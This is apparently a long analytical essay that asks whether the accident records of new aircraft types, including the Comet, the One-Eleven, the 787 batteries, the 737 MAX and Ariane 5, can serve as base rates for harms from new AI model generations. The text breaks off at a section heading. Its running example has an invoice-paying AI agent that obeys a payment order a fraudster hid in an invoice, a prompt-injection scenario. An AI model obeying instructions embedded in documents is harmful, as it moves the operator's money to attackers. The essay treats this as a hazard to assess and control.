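# Do new AI models bring new kinds of hazard? The comparison with new aircraft types

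## The comparison and its four premises

Suppose an airline replaces the Boeing 767s on its route between London and New York with Boeing 787s. The 787 has a different structure and different electrical systems, but it carries the same kind of passengers between the same two airports, through the same weather. Suppose also that a company's accounts staff ask a chat model, an AI program that answers typed questions, about invoices. The company replaces the chat model with a newer one that can operate the company's computers. The newer model opens the invoices, enters them in the accounting system and pays them. The 787 does the same job as the 767, but the newer AI model does work that a clerk used to do.

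The comparison matters to anyone forecasting how much harm new AI models will do. A forecaster usually starts from a base rate, the frequency of an event in a class of past cases. AI has few past cases to count, but aviation has many. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002) covers 1,307 accidents and 395.8 million departures of large commercial jets from 1959 through 2001.

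Some writers on aviation also hold that an aircraft type, meaning a design that an aviation authority approves as a unit, has more accidents when it is new. Allianz's *Global Aviation Safety Study* (2014) reports that failure and accident rates have historically been higher just after an aircraft's introduction and again near the end of its design life. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Reliability* adds that the early period of high failure rates is longer for computerised aircraft, because engineers take longer to learn where design theory falls short in service. Boeing built the 707 for 31 years, according to the *Global Aviation Safety Study*, while the large AI developers release new models several times a year. If AI models go through a similar early period, such frequent replacement would keep the developers' customers in it most of the time.

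The evidence for an early peak is rougher than these statements suggest. Boeing charts accident rates by years since introduction, but it groups the jets by generation, so no single type's early years are visible. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015* cautions that an accident rate is reliable only with at least a million or so flights a year, which a type in its first years rarely has. A more basic objection to applying aviation's figures to AI is that the accounts model took on a new job, whereas the 787 took over an existing one.

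### The terms

Stating that objection exactly requires seven terms that people tend to confuse in ordinary speech. The table applies each term to the airliner and to the accounts model. In the airliner example, a battery overheats, as batteries on two 787s did in January 2013. In the accounts model example, a fraudster has hidden a payment order in the text of an invoice.

| Term | Meaning | The new airliner | The accounts model |
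|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | The job a machine does, with the conditions in which it does it | Carrying passengers between London and New York | Paying the company's invoices |
| Hazard | A condition that can lead to harm | A battery on board that can overheat | A model with authority to pay reads documents from strangers |
| Hazard category | A class of hazards that share a causal path and yield to the same controls | Fire on board | Text in a document acts as an order to the machine that reads it |
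| Defect | A fault in one design that can trigger a hazard | Cells in this battery that short-circuit | A tendency of this model to obey hidden orders |
| Harm | The loss itself | Deaths, or a burnt-out aircraft | Stolen money |
| Control | A design feature, rule or practice that interrupts the path from hazard to harm | A steel case that contains the fire | A rule that a person approves every large payment |
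| Operating history | The record of a system in real use: how much use, in what conditions, with what failures | Flights and routes flown, with every reported fault | Invoices handled, with every wrong payment |

Hazard and harm are easy to confuse because people usually notice a hazard only after the harm. The National Research Council's *Causes of Incidents and Accidents* (1998) illustrates the difference with an aircraft that takes longer than expected to stop after landing, because of several small malfunctions, bad weather and a crew that has lost track of its situation. The hazard is the same wherever this happens, but the harm depends on the length of the runway and what lies beyond it. On a short runway with water at the end, the result can be a catastrophe. If there is grass at the end instead, the aircraft may roll off with minor damage. On a long runway, it stops in time and perhaps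 nobody files a report.

Knowledge about a category of accident carries over from one design to the next. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2024* (2025) lists seven categories that account for most accidents. One is "controlled flight into terrain", in which a crew flies an aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle with no sign of having lost control. Weener (1992) reported in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* that US operators had been losing several aircraft a year in such collisions when, in 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered them to install a device that warns of approaching ground. These losses fell to zero and stayed there for years. The device worked across the fleet because the causal path was the same in every type of aircraft.

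An operating history needs a denominator, the exposure: the number of flights, hours or tasks over which someone counts the failures. Airlines have one because they log every flight. The public record on AI agents, models that take a series of actions through tools with little human direction, is much less complete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that existing incident databases lack activity logs, system details and information about tools. Two of the best-known databases draw on news articles, and an article about one stolen payment leaves out the thousands that went to the right account. The lack of system details is a serious gap because a model cannot make payments by itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes AI models from the AI systems that people build on them, and payments depend on the system's tools and permissions.

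### The argument

With these terms the objection becomes an argument in four premises.

1. A new aircraft type flies a mission that its predecessors flew.
2. Its hazards therefore fall into categories already on record, and only the defects are new.
3. A new AI generation, the set of newly trained models that replaces a developer's previous ones, adds agentic, persuasive or technical capabilities, and people put it to tasks that no predecessor performed.
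4. Those tasks bring hazard categories that no operating history covers.

The conclusion is that the early accident records of new aircraft types are a poor base rate for AI turnover. If the argument is sound, aviation's figures could be either too high or too low for AI.

Premises 1 and 3 are mostly factual. An airline's schedules show whether the 787 flies the 767's routes, and a company's logs show whether any earlier program paid its invoices. But much depends on how a mission is defined. Premise 1 is true of every airliner ever built if a mission is only carrying people from one city to another, but it can be false if the mission includes the conditions of the flight. Weener, then a chief engineer at Boeing, thought that the first jets' poor accident record might reflect older technology in "a new operating environment". Earlier propeller aircraft had landed slowly, on short runways,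 and had been much more forgiving to fly.

Premises 2 and 4 are partly conceptual, because whether a hazard is new depends on how finely one sorts hazards. The list Airbus uses has a heading for the failure of any system or component through its design, manufacture or maintenance. Almost any mechanical defect that brings down an aircraft fits under that heading, however strange it is. If one sorts AI hazards just as coarsely, the hidden payment order is a case of fraud by false invoice, which clerks have long had to watch for. On a finer sorting, it is an attack on a machine that cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from the contents of a document, and the clerks' experience helps less. The argument therefore needs to sort both kinds of hazard by the same rule, because someone who sorts aircraft hazards coarsely and AI hazards finely will reach the conclusion whatever the records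 contain.

Another problem with premise 2 is that its "therefore" assumes hazards come only from an aircraft's mission, when some plainly come from its design. When a design has "novel or unusual" features, the FAA adds requirements called special conditions. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes approving advanced AI models the way the FAA approves aircraft, reports that the Airbus A380 had 32 of them, although airliners had been carrying passengers on long-haul routes for decades. These conditions do not refute premise 2, because a design feature that the existing rules do not cover is not necessarily a new category of hazard. They do show that an unchanged mission is not enough to establish the premise.

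### Type certification and the missing envelope

The argument in this form is a reconstruction. Its central idea appears in Heidy Khlaaf's paper for the security company Trail of Bits, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf started from type certification, the procedure by which an aviation authority approves a particular vehicle design against specific airworthiness requirements. She pointed out that no standard method exists for assuring a "generic" vehicle across every domain. Yet developers offer general-purpose AI models much like generic vehicles, without an operating envelope, a description of the conditions in which the system is designed to work properly. Without that description, an assessor has to consider every application anyone might think of, and Khlaaf judged that this had made such models intractable to evaluate.

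Khlaaf's remedy comes from automated driving. Engineers there write down an "operational design domain" for each system, because a car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf extended the idea to AI in general. The assessor describes the application, the people who use the system or appear in its data, the points at which someone could reach or attack it, the legally protected groups it might affect, and the assets at stake. The assessor then uses that description to identify hazards and scores each one by severity and probability. A model that serves many domains needs a separate assessment for each intended use, because a risk common to several domains can have a different source and different consequences in each. In the invoice example, answering questions about invoices and paying them would need separate assessments,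 even if the same model did both.

Khlaaf's argument strongly supports the idea behind premises 3 and 4, that a good record in one use is weak evidence about another. Her argument is slightly different, because it concerns the range of uses at one time and would hold even for a model that never changed, whereas premise 3 is about what changes between generations. She also didn't draw any conclusion about accident rates.

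Under Khlaaf's remedy, an assessment of the accounts model would list its hazards and grade their severity, but it would not give a forecaster the probability that the score also needs and that a base rate was meant to supply. Khlaaf left estimating likelihoods out of the scope of her paper. Her reason was that the design of any machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot work out its failure rate from the design. In practice, the developer also cannot assess uses that nobody has told it about. The company can assess invoice payment because it chose that use, but the developer's customers find new uses after release.

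### The case for aviation's methods

Other writers treat aviation as a model for AI. In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins, a professor of aviation, compares today's AI companies with the early, much more dangerous years of aviation as a whole, when each firm worked on safety alone and mostly reacted to accidents. Higgins credits much of the change to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which American airlines, unions and government bodies formed in 1997. Its members agreed not to compete on safety and to share their data. Analysts now study flight-recorder data from ordinary flights and can spot a problem, such as approaches to a runway getting too fast, before it causes a crash. Anyone who works in the system can file an anonymous report without fear of punishment. Higgins would like a similar body for AI, and a button in every AI product that reports unsafe output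 to both that body and the company.

The reasoning behind such reports is sound, and the National Research Council explained it for aircraft. An accident results from a chain of events, on average just under four in the American cases it cites, and studying accidents alone mainly helps prevent similar ones. Incidents are far more common and involve many of the same events. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI and asks organisations to treat near misses as data about the health of a deployment. For the company in the example, a near miss would be a hidden payment order that an employee caught before the money left.

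People report such things only if reporting is safe for them. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up a proposal by the scholar Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU's AI Act by separating reports from liability and setting up independent investigators, as aviation does. The paper warns that when operators, regulators and investigators are not separate, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Insurers also have an interest in better reporting. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that each AI developer has detailed logs of its own failures but knows little about anyone else's, and it recommends pooled, anonymous reporting modelled on two aviation programmes.

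*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) makes the bolder claim that DO-178, aviation's standard for certifying software, proves regulators can set measurable safety thresholds for very complex systems. It states that no commercial crash has ever been attributed to a failure of software certified under the standard. That record depends heavily on what counts as a failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave it a false reading, and the software was doing what its designers had specified. Khlaaf stresses that a system can do harm while meeting its specification. *Bounding the Black Box* itself concedes that DO-178 deals with deterministic code, unlike the statistical models of modern AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) likewise says that it is difficult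 to apply best practice from other safety fields to general-purpose AI, and describes quantitative risk assessment for such AI as very nascent.

The proposals for reporting and shared data are compatible with all four premises. If no operating history covers the new tasks, as premise 4 says, developers have a reason to start collecting one, and aviation is a sensible place to learn how. Using aviation's methods would not guarantee its accident rates, though. How quickly models are replaced may be the harder obstacle. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team began with data from decades of jet flights, and the aircraft it studied stayed in service for years afterwards. A company that takes six months to learn how its accounts model goes wrong may have replaced the model by then. It could still apply what it learned about hidden payment orders in general to the new model, but not its figures for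 how often the old one obeyed them.

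## New aircraft types on familiar missions

Airlines have used jets for much the same work since 1958, when regular transatlantic jet services began, so the accident record of jets is a natural test of premises 1 and 2. The 2026 edition of Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* covers that record to the end of 2025 for nearly all Western-built jets that carry more than 40 passengers. It includes only revenue flights, which carry passengers, cargo or mail.

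Airbus divides the jets into four generations by the technology in their cockpits and flight controls. The table gives the last ten-year average fatal accident rate that Airbus shows for each generation. Airbus plots a generation only while its jets make more than a million flights a year, so the rates come from different periods.

| Generation | In service from | Some of its aircraft | Technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
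|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 (around 1981) |
| 2 | 1964 | Boeing 727, early 747s, DC-9 | Better autopilots, automatic throttles | 1.11 (around 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Boeing 757, 767, most 737s | Electronic displays, computerised navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Airbus A320, Boeing 777, 787 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 (2025) |

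In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers carry the pilot's commands to the wings and tail. Airbus' *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°* explains that this allowed flight envelope protection, software that stops a pilot from taking the aircraft past safe speeds and angles.

The record is weak evidence for premise 1, because a study of airliners' revenue flights will always find airliners carrying passengers and cargo. It is more informative about premise 2, because the same main categories of accident appear in every generation and controls against them keep working in later designs. Navigation displays and terrain warnings arrived with the third generation, whose rate of fatal flights into terrain is 87% below the second's. Flight envelope protection arrived with the fourth, whose rate of fatal losses of control is 91% below the third's. Fatal accidents in which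 an aircraft ran off the runway fell by 60% between the third and fourth generations. In the ten years to 2025, fourth-generation jets had no fatal flight into terrain and no fatal loss of control.

The fatal accident rate fell about sixtyfold from the first generation to the fourth. If each generation had brought large new categories of accident, they would have offset these gains. The causes of recent accidents also suggest that this did not happen. Between 2005 and 2025, loss of control, flight into terrain and runway excursions made up 68% of fatal accidents, while system or component failures made up 5%. Most fatal accidents therefore came from situations that any airliner can get into.

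Airbus has a commercial interest in crediting new technology, because it sells aircraft and its jets made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. It acknowledges that regulation, training and safety culture helped too. The first generation's rate also reflects the training and air traffic control of the 1970s. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer, because both rates cover the same ten years.

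The bigger problem for judging new types is that Airbus starts each curve in the generation's tenth year of service. The fourth generation's curve begins in 1997, although the A320 had been flying passengers since 1988, so the chart could not show an early peak if there was one. As in Boeing's chart, grouping by generation also hides types that arrived later. The 787 entered service in 2011 among a large fleet of older fourth-generation jets. Airbus lists the 737 MAX, which airlines first flew in 2017, with third-generation aircraft from the 1980s.

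The count also leaves out most of the best-known cases against premise 2. The Comet crashes of 1954 came before the count's starting date, the One-Eleven crash of 1963 happened on a test flight, and the 787 battery failures of 2013 killed nobody and destroyed no aircraft. Of these well-known cases, only the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fall within its scope. Airbus also left out the crash of a 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause.

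### The Comet's cabin and the One-Eleven's tail

The de Havilland Comet entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner. It carried passengers between cities that propeller aircraft already served, but it cruised at about 35,000 feet, and its cabin had to hold the air pressure of 8,000 feet. On every flight the cabin's skin stretched as the aircraft climbed and relaxed as it came down. Repeated stretching can cause fatigue, in which metal cracks under a load it would easily bear once. In the Comet, the cracks grew from the corners of the windows.

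On 10 January 1954, a Comet flying from Rome to London broke up near the island of Elba while climbing through 27,000 feet. All 35 people on board died, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. The airline, BOAC, grounded its Comets while de Havilland modified them "to cover every possibility", in the FAA's words, quoted in Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. Flights resumed, and three months after the first crash another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

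The early explanations were wrong. According to This Day in Aviation, a history site, people had presumed that a fire caused the first crash and a burst engine the second. Engineers then pressurised a Comet cabin repeatedly until it failed. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP* records that the public inquiry under Lord Cohen concluded that the cabin had failed first in the Elba crash, and in the same basic way as the test cabin.

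De Havilland knew about fatigue and had tested for it, so a defender of premise 2 could call the Comet a familiar hazard with a new defect. However, the company's tests had not revealed the danger, and the authorities had to change their requirements. Aerossurance describes a 1956 British rule requiring manufacturers to test for fatigue on a complete cabin that had not been through strength tests. A heavy load in a strength test can make the metal around a window more resistant to cracking, so that the test cabin outlasts the ones in service.

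The familiar categories may have delayed the discovery. A Comet had broken up in a storm near Calcutta in 1953, and investigators blamed either the gusts or the pilot's handling. The storm is still the official cause of that crash. In 1954, people again looked first at hazards they knew, and de Havilland's modifications did not prevent the crash near Naples.

Fatigue was connected with the Comet's mission, because the Comet flew higher than the aircraft it replaced. But the hazard that destroyed the prototype of the British Aircraft Corporation's One-Eleven came entirely from the aircraft's shape. The One-Eleven was a short-haul jet with engines at the back of the fuselage and a T-shaped tail, in which the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the rear, sat on top of the fin.

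A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The pilot normally recovers by lowering the nose with the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tailplane. On a jet with a T-tail, the disturbed air behind a stalled wing can flow over the tailplane at a steep enough angle. In this condition, called a deep stall, the elevators have too little effect to lower the nose, and the aircraft sinks in a flat attitude that it does not tend to leave.

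The BAC One-Eleven prototype crashed on 22 October 1963 during a series of stall tests, after only 81 hours of flying, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident BAC One-Eleven 200AB G-ASHG*. In the fifth stall, the angle of attack became too high for the elevators to work. All seven people on board died. The official finding, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, was that recovery was impossible.

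A contributor to *One-Eleven crashes*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, lists the remedies as powered elevators, a reshaped front edge to the wing, and a "stick pusher", which moves the control column forward before a stall can deepen. A new hazard can be hard to recognise even when pilots know of it, as the next accident shows. In August 1964, a pilot testing a modified aircraft mistakenly thought he was in a stable stall and released the tail parachute. He was flying at 225 knots, and the wing was meeting the air at an angle of only 6 degrees, according to Aviation Safety Network. Any jet with a similar layout, from any manufacturer, could have the same hazard. A Hawker Siddeley Trident, which also had a T-tail, crashed during stall tests in June 1966, Aviation Safety Network reports.

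Deep stall is a problem for premise 2 because it did not depend on the One-Eleven's future passengers or routes. The test programme found the hazard before any airline had carried passengers in a One-Eleven, but seven people died in the process.

### The rules for the 787's batteries

By the time Boeing designed the 787, the FAA was using special conditions for novel design features that its rules did not cover. A US regulation, 14 CFR 21.16, requires these conditions to make the new feature as safe as the existing rules make ordinary ones. The manufacturer must meet them to get the type approved. The 787 had special conditions on 14 subjects, including its lithium-ion batteries.

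Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries on the 787. The main battery would power selected electrical equipment on the ground and in flight, and an identical battery would start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. The 787 was expected to be the first large airliner with permanently installed, rechargeable lithium-ion batteries.

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) acknowledged that commercial aviation had "limited experience" with lithium-ion batteries. The agency's existing battery rules dated from 1965, with additions in 1977 and 1978 after the growing use of nickel-cadmium batteries in small aircraft had led to more fires and failures. Lithium-ion batteries differed from nickel-cadmium and lead-acid ones in ways those rules did not cover. They were more prone to thermal runaway, in which a cell's own heat raises its temperature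 and pressure uncontrollably. Some also contained a flammable liquid. The older batteries did not, so the FAA had never applied its rules on flammable fluids to airliner batteries.

The agency could describe these hazards despite aviation's limited experience because other industries, including makers of mobile phones and electric vehicles, had already run into them. It set nine requirements:

1. The cells must stay at safe temperatures and pressures during charging and discharging, and the installation must not explode if the charging or monitoring system fails.
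2. The design must rule out self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure.
3. Explosive or toxic gases from a battery must not build up in hazardous quantities inside the aircraft.
4. The installation must meet the existing fire-protection rules for flammable fluids.
5. Corrosive fluids or gases that escape must not damage nearby structure or equipment badly enough to cause a major failure.
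6. The heat from a short circuit in the battery, or in any single cell, must not have a hazardous effect on the structure or on essential systems.
7. The system must control the charging rate automatically and disconnect the battery from its charger if it overheats or fails.
8. If safe operation depends on a battery, the crew must get a warning when its charge is too low for departure.
9. The maintenance instructions must include regular checks of battery capacity and procedures for storing spares.

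The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, asked the FAA to require a means of putting out a battery fire in flight. It later explained that its main concern was preventing such a fire. The FAA replied that the requirements were intended to do that, and it issued them unchanged. The FAA had therefore described both thermal runaway and the internal short circuit that could start it more than five years before the batteries failed.

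### Boeing's estimate and the failures of January 2013

Writing down the hazard did not show how often it would occur. The fullest account of what followed is *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

In Boeing's safety assessment, a battery that released smoke and fire would be a catastrophic event, which has to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. A battery that vented, or released smoke or gas, without fire would be a hazardous event, for which the limit is one in 10 million flight hours. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it added protection against overcharging. It accepted that a short circuit inside a cell could make that cell vent, but assumed that the neighbouring cells would survive.

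That assumption rested mainly on one test. In November 2006 the battery's Japanese manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a steel nail through a cell in a fully charged battery to create an internal short circuit. The cell heated up and smoked, but the cells beside it did not vent. GS Yuasa had tested a preproduction battery at a normal temperature for the equipment bay instead of the battery's permitted maximum of 158°F. It also had not electrically grounded the battery's case, as it would be in the aircraft. After the failures of 2013, investigators ran a similar test at 158°F, and the runaway spread to every cell. Japan's accident investigators ran three tests of their own, and the runaway spread in the two with a grounded case.

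The predicted rate was based on about 14,000 industrial lithium-ion cells that GS Yuasa had in service. They had a similar mechanical design, and none had failed. GS Yuasa used this record to estimate a failure rate for the industrial cells and applied a similar rate to the 787's cells. Boeing put the rate of cell venting at about one in 10 million flight hours. The NTSB accepted that this method was standard practice for parts that work under similar stresses, but it found no documented analysis of whether the stresses were similar. It pointed out that only the aircraft cells would go through repeated changes of altitude.

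On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston. The 183 passengers and 11 crew had already left. The airline had received the aircraft less than three weeks earlier, and it had flown 169 hours. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and found heavy smoke and two small flames at the battery that started the auxiliary power unit. Firefighters took about 80 minutes to get the battery out, and one suffered a minor burn when, he said, the battery "exploded".

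On 16 January, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed soon after take-off on a flight from Yamaguchi to Tokyo, and the pilots made an emergency landing at Takamatsu. Both Japanese airlines stopped flying their 787s that day. The FAA then issued an emergency order that grounded US 787s until their operators had modified the battery system or taken other approved action, and authorities in other countries followed.

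By then all the 787s in service had flown less than 52,000 hours between them. How unlikely were two such events at the rate Boeing predicted? If the events are independent and the rate is constant, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. The expected number, m, is 52,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.0052. The probability of two or more events is then

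1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m) ≈ 0.0000135,

or about 1 in 74,000. Even one event had a probability of only about 1 in 190.

Each 787 carried two of these batteries, and if Boeing's rate applied to each battery separately, the probability rises to about 1 in 19,000. If the batteries shared a manufacturing fault, the failures were not independent, and two failures would be less surprising than the formula suggests, though still no more likely than one. There is also a selection effect, because nobody would do this calculation for a part that had worked. But if an airliner had 1,000 parts with predictions like this one, all of them correct, the chance that any part would fail at least this often would still be only about 1 in 74.

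It is therefore much more likely that Boeing's estimate was wrong than that the two events were bad luck. Two events in 52,000 hours is one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two events are too few to give a precise rate, but even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval is more than 40 times Boeing's figure.

Investigators traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of two neighbouring cells. Thermal runaway then spread from that cell through the battery. The investigators never learned what caused the short circuit, because the heat had destroyed the evidence. At GS Yuasa's factory, they found that the manufacturing process could leave wrinkles in a cell's windings and debris inside the cell, and that inspections could miss both. The NTSB also attributed the fire to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of an internal short circuit, and to the FAA's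 failure to notice this. The FAA's engineers never required a test in which a cell went into thermal runaway, although the second of the agency's nine special conditions required a design that prevented thermal runaway. The NTSB said one likely reason was that nobody had clearly linked each special condition to the evidence that would satisfy it.

Boeing's redesign made a short circuit less likely and put more insulation between the cells. It also enclosed the battery in sealed stainless steel, with a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The enclosure went beyond what the special conditions required, and it would contain the heat and smoke even if the cause of the short circuit was never found. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013, and the 787s could fly again once operators had installed them.

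### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is less clearly a new type, because Boeing developed it from earlier 737s and the FAA approved it as a change to an existing design. Airlines flew it on the same routes, often with the same pilots. But Boeing had given it larger engines and mounted them higher and further forward. When the aircraft flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the nose rise more easily than on earlier 737s.

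To compensate, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle became too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large movable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It used only one angle sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave falsely high readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The two crashes killed 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the type.

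A stabiliser that moves without a command was already a known hazard on the 737, and pilots had a procedure for it. They switched off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser and turned a wheel to move it by hand. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise an MCAS failure and follow this procedure. But MCAS worked in bursts, the false reading also set off other warnings, and the pilots' manuals had not described the software before the first crash. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor but then could not move the stabiliser by hand.

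Boeing had added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably when near a stall, so a safeguard against one old hazard had created a new way for another old hazard to occur.

### How much a familiar mission rules out

These cases are mostly consistent with Premise 1. Only the Comet casts some doubt on it, and only if flight altitude counts as part of the mission.

If the categories are broad enough, all four cases support premise 2's claim that a new type's hazards are of kinds already on record, since aircraft had broken up, stalled, caught fire and suffered runaway stabilisers before. But controls that work for one hazard in a category should work for the others, and in these cases the usual controls were not enough. Lowering the nose, the usual way to recover from a stall, was impossible in a deep stall. The battery rules written for nickel-cadmium cells were inadequate for lithium-ion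 ones, although whether that makes a lithium-ion fire a new category depends on how one sorts hazards.

The claim that only defects are new is harder to defend, because some technologies that were new to airliners brought hazards that later designs using them would also have to deal with. The reliance of MCAS on a single sensor was a defect in one design, but deep stall came with a layout that several manufacturers used. Thermal runaway is a hazard of lithium-ion batteries in general, and the FAA had already set similar special conditions for those of the Airbus A380. Fatigue from repeated pressurisation threatens every airliner that flies high.

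Premise 2 is therefore a good generalisation with exceptions. A familiar mission narrows the search for new hazards. If the routes, runways and passengers stay the same, a new hazard has to come mainly from a change in the aircraft, and engineers can list most of those changes before the aircraft carries passengers. Examining such changes led the FAA to write about thermal runaway in 2007 and test pilots to stall the One-Eleven on purpose. This method can still miss hazards, because someone has to recognise that a change matters, and few people outside Boeing saw MCAS as a significant one.

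A list of hazards is less helpful to a forecaster, because it does not include their rates. The FAA's list included the right hazard in 2007, but Boeing's estimate of how often a cell would vent was still too low, probably by a factor of hundreds. The industrial cells had a clean record, but only from use on the ground. Airliners had long carried passengers across the Pacific, but GS Yuasa's cells had not been used on those flights before.

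## Known machines on new missions

The 787 and the 737 MAX were new or altered aircraft on old missions. Premises 3 and 4 concern a change of mission, and aviation has examples of that too. Separating the machine from the mission helps in comparing these cases, because either can be new without the other.

| | Known mission | New mission |
|---|---|---|
| **Known machine** | The Boeing 767 between London and New York, after years on the route | The guidance unit of the Ariane 4 rocket, reused on Ariane 5; twin-engined jets on their first routes far from airports |
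| **New machine** | The Boeing 787 on the 767's routes | The V-22 Osprey, which lands like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane |

The accounts model in the opening example is a new machine on a new mission. The company's old chat model would have been a known machine on a new mission if the company had let it pay the invoices.

A mission can be more or less new. Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 both put satellites into orbit, and only the flight conditions were new for Ariane 5, but they were enough to destroy it.

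### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5 took off from Kourou, in French Guiana, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's attitude and movement. The system's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

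The fault was in a part of the software that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This allowed the crew to restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it because its launch sequence was different, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

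While it ran, the alignment function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the value exceeded this limit and the conversion caused an error.

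The specification required the unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The back-up unit ran identical software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned until it met the oncoming air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

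The programmers had identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That was true of horizontal velocity only on Ariane 4. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

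That omission also weakened the tests. The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental conditions, but not with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units fully qualified. According to Lions, a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. After the accident, engineers ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

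The European Space Agency accepted the board's recommendations. In *Ariane 501* (1996), it promised to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault, and test the units on real trajectories.

Flight 501 supports only half of premise 4. Ariane 4's operating history did not cover the new mission, so the old failure rate was useless, even though the software was the same and the job sounded the same. But the hazard was of a known kind. Numerical overflow is an old problem in computing, and the software already had the usual control, a check on the conversion, for four other variables.

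### What a clean record shows about software

A software fault causes a failure whenever the program receives an input that triggers it, not through wear or by chance. The set of triggering inputs depends only on the program, but the probability that a flight produces at least one of them also depends on the mission. For the overflow error, that probability was practically zero on Ariane 4's trajectory and practically one on Ariane 5's. Even a thousand more successful Ariane 4 flights would have given no evidence about the probability on Ariane 5.

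The same reasoning explains why the back-up failed. On Ariane 5, it ran a copy of the same program, so it had the same F, and it received nearly the same inputs. A spare protects well against random failures in mechanical parts because two copies rarely break at the same moment. Lions criticised the Ariane programme's culture of addressing only random hardware failures.

Standards for safety-critical software restrict the use of service records as evidence. DO-178C, the 2011 edition of aviation's software standard, lets an applicant offer a program's service history in place of some of the usual evidence. The applicant has to show that the earlier use is relevant to the proposed one, that people reported problems reliably, and that later changes to the software have not undermined the record. If the operating environments differ, the applicant has to do more verification.

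IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has a similar rule for components that a manufacturer wants to call "proven in use". The conditions of earlier use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them, including anything that could trigger a hidden fault, such as the functions people use, how they use them, and the connections to other systems. Where the conditions differ, the manufacturer must show through analysis and testing that the differences do not matter. Only periods in which people effectively detected and reported failures count towards the record.

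Ariane 4's flights would have failed this test on the trajectory alone. The Lions inquiry board similarly warned against treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation. It also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operating limits, much like the operating envelope that Khlaaf found missing from general-purpose AI models.

A physical part's record also depends, though less heavily, on how the part is used, as Boeing found when it relied on the record of industrial cells to predict failures in the 787's batteries.

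### Twin-engined airliners far from airports

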